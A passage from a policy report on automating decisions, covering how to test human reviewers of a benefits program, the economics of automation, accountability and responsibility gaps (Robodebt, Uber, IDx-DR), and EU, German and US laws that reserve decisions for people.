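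Caseworkers could decide some claims each week without the program to keep up their skills, as Bainbridge advised for operators. The office could also slip refusals it knows are wrong into the reviewer's pile, so that she sees errors more often and learns at once whether she caught them. But a reviewer who expects more errors may also override more correct refusals.

### How to tell whether a reviewer helps

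A reviewer is most likely to make the process safer when she has information the program lacks, such as what a claimant said on the phone, and the time and authority to act on it. She also helps when wrongly overriding the program does little harm, as when a check before cutting off someone's income risks only a few days' extra payment. If she has a minute per file and only the information the program had, she can do little except agree, and her review only makes the process look safer, even if the law requires her signature.

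The office can test this easily because it has the program's answer on file. When the choice is only whether to pay or refuse, every change the reviewer makes either corrects an error or creates one. Other staff could re-examine only the changed decisions, without knowing which answer was the program's. If the reviewer was right about more than half of them, she reduced the number of errors. The reviewer in the first example changed 238 refusals and was right about 40 of them, or 17%.

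The planted errors would expose a reviewer who approved everything, but this check would not, since she would have made no changes to examine. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate would probably lie between about 28% and 54%. Before the test starts, the office should decide what catch rate it requires and how many wrong payments it would accept to prevent one wrong refusal.

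Engineers may also tolerate more errors in a program if they expect a reviewer to catch them. Measuring this effect would need several offices, with some chosen at random to use the program alone and the others to add a reviewer. Independent staff would then compare the total harm from errors in each group, including wrongful overrides.

Testing whether staff can take over requires a different trial. Offices could switch the program off on randomly chosen days, without warning, and compare their caseworkers' decisions with those at similar offices that had never used it. The Polish centres nearly ran this trial but had no comparison group of doctors who had kept working without AI.

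## Is what pays to automate the same as what should be automated?

A company usually decides whether to automate a task by asking whether the machine costs less than the people, a simpler question than whether a reviewer would help. Most managers apply the first maxim this way, and it often gives the right answer for society too. Suppose a bakery pays a worker 100 a day to shape dough, and a machine would do it equally well for 60. If she can soon earn 100 at another bakery, the country gets the same bread plus a day of her work elsewhere, worth 100, for the 60 the machine costs. The gain of 40 goes to the owner or, if bakeries compete, to people who buy bread.

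The example works only because her wage matches what her work is worth elsewhere and she finds the other job quickly. It also requires the company to bear the cost of the machine's mistakes. A benefits office that looks only at its own budget will count a wrongly refused claim as a saving if nobody notices the mistake.

### When a job pays more than the alternatives

Companies compare a machine with the wage they pay, not with what the worker could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study what happens when the two differ. Some jobs pay more than the same person could get in another job, perhaps because of a union contract or a licensing rule, or because the employer pays extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call the difference a rent. (Extra pay for danger or for a rare skill doesn't count.)

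Suppose a worker earns 135 a day and could earn 100 elsewhere, and a machine would do her job for 120. Her employer saves 15 by replacing her, so the machine passes the cost test. But she loses 35, so the two of them together are 20 worse off, because the machine costs 120 and frees labour worth only 100.

The gap in this example matches the American average. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that the loss of these better-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. The country's net gain was therefore small, and far less than what companies saved.

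These figures come from a model in which rents are fixed. If the worker could offer to stay for 110, she and her employer would both do better than with the machine, and nothing would be wasted. A defender of the cost test could also argue that governments should remove the licensing rule and leave the machine alone. That would correct the price, but the worker would still lose her higher wage.

A machine can also pass the cost test by a tiny margin. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the same two economists called such machines "so-so technologies". Automation takes tasks away from workers, but if it makes goods much cheaper, people buy more and companies hire for the tasks that remain. A machine that is 1% cheaper than a worker passes the test and displaces her just as surely as one that is 80% cheaper, but it creates hardly any new demand for labour.

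### Workers who cannot wait

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find a reason to slow automation even if a government doesn't care about equality. When machines take over an occupation, its workers earn less at first and recover as they retrain or find other work. They would like to borrow against their later earnings in the meantime, but lenders mostly refuse.

A company discounts the future at the market interest rate. If that rate is 5%, it treats 100 today as worth 105 next year. A displaced worker who is behind on her rent might gladly give up 150 next year for 100 today, but nobody will lend to her on those terms. Companies don't take this into account, so they automate too fast. Slowing automation would keep her wage higher in the years when she most needs the money, though some output would be lost later.

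Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model to the American economy, using data on how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Left alone, automation took 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy stretched that to 22 years, with a tax on investment in automation that began at about 5%, rose to about 7% over a decade and then fell to roughly zero by year 25. They measured the benefit as the equivalent percentage change in what people can consume:

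| Group | Effect of slowing automation |
|---|---|
| Workers whose occupation is automated | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Everyone together | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small, and its size is uncertain. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated it at 4%, twenty times as much, so it evidently depends heavily on how the model is built. In the published version, they still found a gain when they varied their assumptions, and it was larger when displaced workers' wages fell behind faster than they had in the American data. That matters if AI displaces people faster than earlier machines did.

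Compensating displaced workers would avoid the delay but be expensive. To help them as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $19,000, or roughly $1.1 trillion in all. Beraja and Zorzi also point out that a government need not tax automation on balance. Many tax codes subsidise investment, and the government could reduce that subsidy for a while.

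This argument is about how fast to automate. By its reasoning, the best tax in the long run is zero and machines still end up with the same tasks, so it gives no reason to keep any particular task with people. It does count against the view of Mechanize's founders, who want full automation to come sooner.

### Lost customers and cheaper goods

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competing companies will automate too much, even if they all see the problem coming, because displaced workers are also customers. For example, in a market of ten identical companies, replacing one worker might save her employer 100, but she would then spend less, which would cost the ten companies 150 in total. Her employer would bear only 15 of that, so it would go ahead. If all ten did the same, each would save 100 and lose 150. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each company would gain by breaking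 it.

This is a weaker reason to slow automation than the borrowing problem, because governments have other ways to restore spending. Fornaro and Wolf argue in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) that a central bank can turn an AI slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. But its ability to do this is limited, because rates may already be near zero and AI may make it harder to raise employment without raising inflation.

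The main reply to all these arguments is that slower automation also means more expensive goods. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices, which leads people to consume and invest more, and that this growth has always required more workers in the end. ITIF, an American think tank, therefore wants governments to help workers adjust and not interfere with the pace of AI. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* adds that companies that adopt robots increase employment more than those that don't, though perhaps partly because jobs are lost at their rivals.

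Cheaper goods are a real benefit, and a tax on all AI would hold back the very useful kinds along with the so-so ones. But Beraja and Zorzi's calculation already includes the lost output, which is why other workers and new generations end up slightly worse off in it. The fact that total employment has always recovered also doesn't help a displaced worker this year. To rebut the case for slowing down, ITIF would have to show that workers move or borrow more easily than the model assumes, or that retraining would achieve the same result at a lower cost.

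### The price of the last few errors

Even a company that cares only about its own costs may not want to automate a whole task, because each improvement in an AI system's accuracy tends to cost more than the one before (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). The paper uses "partial automation" for any arrangement in which AI does some of the work and people do the rest, whether or not those people also have to monitor the AI.

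If people doing a whole task cost *W*, AI could in principle do a share *δ* of it, the system actually takes over a share *r* of that part, and the system costs *K*, the total is

*W* × (1 − *δr*) + *K*

Raising *r* saves wages at a steady rate while *K* climbs ever more steeply, so the cheapest point is often somewhere in the middle. Suppose an office spends $100,000 a year on reading forms, all of which AI could do in principle. A program that takes over 80% of the work costs $20,000 a year, one that takes over 95% costs $50,000, and one that does everything costs $150,000. Several offices could also share the cost of one program. The total for each office would then be:

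| Offices sharing the program | 80% automated | 95% automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **$40,000** | $55,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | $22,000 | **$10,000** | $15,000 |
| 100 | $20,200 | $5,500 | **$1,500** |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in American data. They looked at 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage, and estimated what it would cost to train image-recognition systems to do them as accurately as the people who do them now. If each company had to develop its own system, it would be worthwhile to automate only 10.8% of the automatable work, measured by pay (8.4% partially and 2.4% fully). If everyone in the economy who does the same task shared one system, the figure would be 99.6%, with 95.8% fully automated.

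They conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only where companies build systems alone. Many companies now rent general-purpose models that millions of others also use, which is much closer to sharing systems across an industry. Some tasks may stay with people longer because they are complicated. If each industry shared its systems, 24% of airport security screeners' working time could be automated, nearly all of it fully. For zoologists, who may have to tell hundreds of species apart, the figure is about 6%, none of it fully.

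The estimates cover only vision, and even full sharing would affect less than 4% of all American pay. They also assume a machine is good enough once it errs as rarely as a person, however much harm each error does. The cheapest mix of human and machine work may be bad for safety. When companies in the same industry shared a system and chose partial automation, the system typically took over more than 90% of the visual work. If the people doing the rest must also catch the system's mistakes, they will do so with very little practice.

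### Tasks that depend on their neighbours

Comparing costs one task at a time, as this report has done so far, can give a manager the wrong answer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why. When AI does one step of a job, someone usually has to check the result. When it does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, a person can check just the last step instead of every one.

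Their example has three steps. If an attempt fails, the worker has the AI try again, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by the chance of success.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 35.4. But if AI does all three, the worker checks only the final result, which takes 4. The whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the expected total is 15.6. AI should therefore do the second step, even though it fails 70% of the time and a person would do that step in half the time.

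The order of the steps can matter as much as the steps themselves. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of the four steps. If those two are next to each other, the company saves time by giving both to AI. If steps that AI does poorly come between them, the cheapest choice is to use no AI.

There is some sign of this in how people use AI. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. This is only a correlation, and for most occupations a language model inferred the order of the tasks.

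The calculation also assumes that the worker notices every failure. If she missed one in ten, about 22% of the results she accepts from the three-step chain would be wrong, compared with about 1% if AI did only the third step. The chain saves time by removing checks, so a company that chains tasks needs a much better final check than one that doesn't.

This is a problem for any test that assesses tasks separately. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the second step and still disagree about who should do it, because one looked at the step alone and the other at the whole job. The Santander protocol's warning about mostly automated processes addresses some of this problem, but the protocol still assesses each role without considering the neighbouring ones. Keeping a task human on principle also becomes more burdensome when steps depend on each other. If a law required a person to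 do the second step, which takes 6 by hand, it would break the chain and raise the total from 15.6 to 35.4. That increase may be justified, but legislators who looked only at the second step would badly underestimate it.

### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have automated customer service and then partly reversed the decision. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of more than 800 agents by late 2025.

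The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant.

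Both companies applied the cost test with bad figures. Klarna underestimated what poor service would cost it, and the bank misjudged how much work would remain. MIT Sloan describes a similar, older case in which Tesla tried to fully automate its Californian car plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake. These cases are good evidence that managers can be too optimistic about how much a machine will save.

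These reversals are poor evidence of how often automation fails, since a company whose automation works has nothing to reverse. The reasons companies give may also be incomplete. The bank was in a public dispute with its union, and Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public. A chatbot's failure to satisfy customers in 2025 is weak evidence of what a better one can do now.

Klarna and the bank also had reasons to correct their mistakes. Klarna's customers could use another payment company, and the bank still had to answer its phones. But if a program wrongly refuses someone's benefits claim, she can't take it to a rival office. If she gives up, the office spends less, and the automation looks like a success in the office's accounts.

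## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong?

A claimant who can't take her case to a rival office needs someone who has to answer for the refusal. People call this accountability, but the word covers four different things. The office that runs a program and the company that made it can each supply some of them:

| | The office | The maker |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Yes, if the program records the facts and rules behind each refusal | Only in general terms, and it may call them a trade secret |
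| Being open to blame | Yes, if it should have known the program was unfit | Yes, if it was careless or hid the program's limits |
| Paying compensation | Yes | Yes, if a law or contract requires it |
| Putting the matter right | It can reverse the refusal but usually can't repair the program | It can repair the program but can't reverse the refusal |

The program can at most print reasons. As Moor remarked, nobody can sue a computer.

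Having one of the four doesn't guarantee the others. An insurer can pay a claimant without explaining anything, and a caseworker may understand what went wrong but have no power to change it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how explanations get lost when governments automate. Discretion moves from caseworkers, whom claimants can question, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Some American states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.

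### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued mostly about blame. A responsibility gap is harm done by a machine for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea with an argument that runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose what to do.
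2. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions settle who has control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.
3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Because it learns by trial and error, its mistakes are part of how it works and not a manufacturing flaw.
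4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it is too fast or knows more than its operator.
5. When such a machine does harm, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, but the designers made the safer choice and warned of the program's limits. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose, which is to serve places without one. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws instead.

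His third step fits many current programs poorly, because they stop learning before release and change only when the maker updates them. Their error rates are predictable, even though individual mistakes are still hard to predict. Matthias dismissed such statistics too quickly when he argued that they don't guarantee against errors and so don't help assign responsibility. An office that knows 1% of its program's refusals are wrong can expect about 100 wrong refusals in every 10,000, even though it can't tell which claimants will suffer. People are normally responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others.

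The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He began with a condition for fighting a just war, that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He then imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who could stand trial:

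- **The programmers** are not responsible if they warned of the risk, or if the weapon has learned to make choices they could not predict. Parents, likewise, don't answer for what their grown children do.
- **The commander** would be responsible for a shell that landed in the wrong place, but it is unfair to blame her for a target that the weapon chose.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible unless someone can punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

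Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He expected that requiring a person to approve each attack would help only temporarily, because combat would become too fast for human decisions and armies that kept the requirement would lose to those that didn't.

### Is there really a gap?

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to bear the blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same example to argue that someone can still be responsible. Most people would blame the officer who armed the child, because he knew what might happen and that he couldn't stop it. Similarly, a driver with epilepsy who hits a cyclist during a seizure has no control over the car at that moment, but she took the risk when she set off. On this view, a responsibility gap remains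 only if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

This is a good answer to Matthias, but the chapter is less convincing when it names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious candidate for blame. Someone who hires a driverless taxi can't inspect its software or change how it drives. The company knows the crash rate and can reduce it, so it fits the chapter's own conditions much better.

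Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, it makes no sense to demand that someone be responsible. Tigard adds that our practices of holding others responsible can stretch to cover new technology. His argument is a useful warning against insisting on a culprit, since nobody looks for one when lightning burns down a barn. But unlike lightning, a program is in use because an office chose to buy it, and a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses still needs an explanation and her money, even if nobody deserves blame.

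John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks we should welcome some of them. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whichever she saves, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this spares her only if nobody blames her for the result. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, in which nobody can meet every obligation. He adds that the machine must be reliable and that people should openly discuss beforehand whether to use it. If it does serious harm that nobody expected, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims.

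The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who hand such a choice to a machine are as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless in referring a dispute to an arbitrator, however painful the ruling. This is a good defence of the doctor, but a weaker one of managers who set or approve the priorities that the machine applies. Danaher also thinks it can be better if the machine doesn't reveal how it weighed the patients, but that would protect the staff by denying a grieving family the reasons. His argument also applies to few refusals at a benefits office, because the rules settle most claims and so few refusals are tragic in his sense.

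A more practical answer is to decide in advance who pays. Legislators can make a company liable for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. A European Union directive counts software as a product, so an injured person must show that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damaged property, among other things, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed benefit payment.

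Liability can close the gap in compensation without closing the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may simply pay, and that careless work goes unpunished when nobody can prove harm. Suppose a program's mistakes cause 50,000 in harm a year and its maker could prevent them all for 30,000. The maker would repair the program if it had to pay for all the harm. But if only one victim in five complains, it pays 10,000 and leaves the program as it is.

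### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to the system takes the blame for its failure, even though they controlled it only in part. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it.

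Pilots risk being blamed when automation fails, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), because American regulations make them legally responsible for the aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does. After the crash of Air France flight 447, it was easier to ask why the co-pilot pulled the nose up than why his airline had never trained him to fly by hand at high altitude.

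In 2018 a test car that Uber was running in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people do this kind of job badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for relying on too narrow an idea of control.

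The benefits office could easily create a crumple zone. If its reviewer catches 40 of the program's 100 wrong refusals, her signature is on the other 60. The manager can tell an angry claimant that a person approved the decision, and the program's maker can say the program only gave advice. Without the reviewer, the claimant could only have blamed the office or the program. Now the claimant can blame a named caseworker, who has the least power of anyone involved to improve either. Keeping a person in the process can therefore weaken accountability, much as Green warned about human oversight in government. To prevent this, the office would have to hold the reviewer responsible only for errors that she had the information, time and authority to correct.

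### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division, not machine learning. Australia pays unemployment benefit fortnightly and reduces it for any fortnight in which the recipient earns more than a small amount. The government took people's yearly incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. This averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight.

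Suppose a worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned over $100 in a fortnight. She truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to $50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

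Officials had previously used averaging mostly as a last resort, after trying to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department left recipients to explain the mismatch, often by finding payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If they didn't reply, or had lost the records, it used the average and demanded the money. This reversed the normal burden of proof, which falls on whoever claims the debt.

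The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It also found that the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The scheme began the following year without one, and the government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

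The four kinds of accountability came at very different times. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts calculated by averaging as early as 2017. The department applied those rulings only to the people concerned and kept using the same system for everyone else. Refunds began in 2020. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation that year, and a further A$475 million in 2025.

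Assigning blame to individuals came last. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred several people for possible prosecution or discipline. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. The penalties included fines and demotions, but the inquiry could not penalise those who had already left the public service. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

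The formula was completely predictable and officials could have switched it off on any day, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that large organisations can produce gaps without any learning machine, because so many people each contribute a little, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes this problem from a true gap, since several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much each of them is to blame. For years, though, the practical result for the recipients was much the same as if there had been a true gap.

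### Makers who accept liability

In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI they allowed to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients at ordinary clinics, it detected 87% of those who needed to see a specialist and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that all makers of autonomous diagnostic systems must do the same.

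IDx-DR is used in clinics that have no specialist to check its results, and it does the kind of work that Matthias thought would leave nobody responsible. The maker can't predict which patients the program will fail, but it can expect from the trial that the program will miss about 13 of every 100 patients who need a specialist, and an insurer can set a price for covering those misses.

Even with the promise, a patient may still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have saved her sight, and that the miss was a fault and not one of the errors the maker had disclosed. The promise also covers only programs that work alone. If a program only advises, the doctor generally remains responsible for the diagnosis. A company can therefore sell very similar software as an assistant and leave most of the liability with the doctor, which gives it a reason to keep a person in place to take the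 blame.

### Accountability as a test

These cases suggest that a task should be automated only if a named party can explain each decision, correct it and pay for any harm it causes. This test deliberately leaves out blame, because nobody can promise in advance that someone will be at fault, and an organisation that had to blame someone for every error would probably choose the employee closest to it.

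In this form the test is too weak, because Robodebt would have passed it. A named department was responsible, anyone could explain its formula, and it had the power to cancel debts and plenty of money to compensate people. But it had no obligation to explain, cancel or compensate until a court was about to rule. The test should therefore require the named party to give its reasons before a decision takes effect, correct mistakes by a fixed date, and compensate victims without making them prove it was careless. Robodebt would have failed this version because the department could not show that the debts existed.

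| Task | Explain | Correct | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading benefit forms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing benefits with a contractor's secret software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling the floodgates above a town | Yes | Not in time | Only with a government guarantee |
| Choosing targets in war | Perhaps | No | Rarely |

Automating benefit refusals would pass the test if the office bought only software whose maker discloses the reasons for each refusal. Floodgates and weapons are harder cases because nobody can reverse a death, though that is equally true when a person operates them. An automatic insulin pump can also give a fatal dose before anyone wakes, but forbidding it would cause deaths. It is more sensible to require the named party to reverse a decision where possible and otherwise to stop the machine before it repeats the mistake. The pump passes if its maker can quickly warn users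 and withdraw it. A weapon might also pass if its commander could recall it and her government paid the victims' families, but this would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to bear the guilt.

Two assessors can easily agree on whether a contract names a party, sets a deadline and includes insurance. They are more likely to disagree about explanations, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The office could test an explanation by giving its stated facts and rules to a caseworker who doesn't know the result. If she can't reach the same decision from them, the explanation fails.

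A more accurate program would not change the result of this test, but a better contract could. A wealthy company could pass with a very inaccurate program if it explained, reversed and paid for thousands of mistakes a year. The office therefore also has to compare the expected losses.

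## Which decisions laws reserve for people, and by what criterion

The benefits office can't settle all of this itself, because some laws already reserve decisions for people. Legislators had to define those decisions, so each law is an attempt at a test. Some laws select decisions by how much they affect someone, others by how risky they are, how much judgment they take, whether they are refusals, or what kind of relationship they belong to. Aviation regulators instead ask for proof of equal safety. A good criterion needs a clear boundary, and a reviewer who merely signs shouldn't be enough to satisfy it. It also matters whether the rule would still apply to a much better machine.

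### Significant effects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, uses the seriousness of a decision's effects as its criterion. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

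Assessors could easily disagree about whether a small decision is significant. In a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Not everyone would call that refusal significant, though everyone would say so if it had been a mortgage.

A bank could try to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every refusal. Courts have made this harder. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Earlier that year the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision,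 because the company hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part. These rulings depend on what the reviewer actually did, which outsiders can seldom find out without going to court.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus package. The right would become a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also settle what "necessary" for a contract means. Under a strict reading, the contract exception is something like Endsley's rule. A bank employee could decide almost any loan application, so the bank hardly ever needs a program to do it. Under the Commission's wording, automation could be necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

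In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), Europe's data protection authorities objected to the new wording of Article 22. They accepted that a bank shouldn't have to avoid automation just because an employee could in theory make the decision, but they feared that companies would read the wording as permission to automate whenever there was a contract. In their view, automation is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive means is available, "automated or not". They also wanted Article 22 to remain a prohibition, as the Court had interpreted it in the SCHUFA case, so that it protects people even if they never invoke it.

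The Council of the EU, in which national governments negotiate, moved towards the authorities' position. An explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, proposed keeping a prohibition with limited exemptions. A recital, an explanatory passage before an EU law's articles, would clarify that a decision can be necessary even if a person could take it. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again framed Article 22 as a right with exceptions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final law could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new one.

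A program that never made a mistake would still fall under Article 22, because accuracy isn't one of the exceptions. But the authorities' reading of "necessary" would permit more automation as machines improved, because once a program decided loans much faster and more fairly than any employee, the employee would no longer be an equally effective alternative.

### High risk

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, scoring exams and assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For most uses of facial recognition to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

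None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law was published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, it starts in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

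A list gives assessors more guidance than the word "significant". The benefits office can find its refusal program on the list. It is less clear whether the high-risk rules apply to its form-reading program, because a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt unless it profiles people. The Act also covers only AI, and its definition excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered the calculations behind Robodebt.

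Article 14 does not reserve any decision for a person. Under the AI Act, the office could let its program refuse claims alone, provided someone competent could monitor and stop it. The Act requires organisations to give overseers training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A reviewer who caught 4% could satisfy it about as well as one who caught 40%. Green found the same weakness in older oversight policies.

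A very accurate program would still be covered at first, because the list is organized by use, not error rate. But the Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, so the criterion ultimately depends on performance.

### Discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure reserves decisions that require judgment for people. Since 2017, it has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose how to respond to the facts, such as whether to make an owner demolish an illegal extension. They have a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to their evaluation, such as when they grade an exam answer.

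This is the nearest any legislature has come to Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. The boundary is fairly clear to German lawyers, who have argued over the two concepts for decades, but most people would draw it elsewhere. German law finds no margin of assessment in a phrase like "good cause" for a late claim if a court can fully review how the official applied it, even though applying it seems to take a lot of judgment. The general rule could then allow a program to decide whether having a dying mother is good cause for missing a deadline.

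Under a separate rule, German benefits offices may fully automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official, but they must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. Similarly, if a taxpayer fills in the special field on a German tax return for facts that don't fit the standard boxes, an official looks at that part of the return. This arrangement is clever because the person who knows that a case is unusual can take it out of automated processing.

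Under the general rule, even a program with excellent judgment could not exercise an official's discretion alone. An authority can get around this by having an official approve whatever the program proposes, since the decision is then no longer fully automated. The legislature can also change a law to say that officials "must" do something where it used to say they "may". The office can then automate the decision, but it has to treat an unusual claimant like everyone else.

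### Refusals

Several American states have focused on decisions that go against someone. Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and they increasingly use software to do so. Under a California law in force since January 2025, software may approve a request by itself, but only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review such refusals personally.

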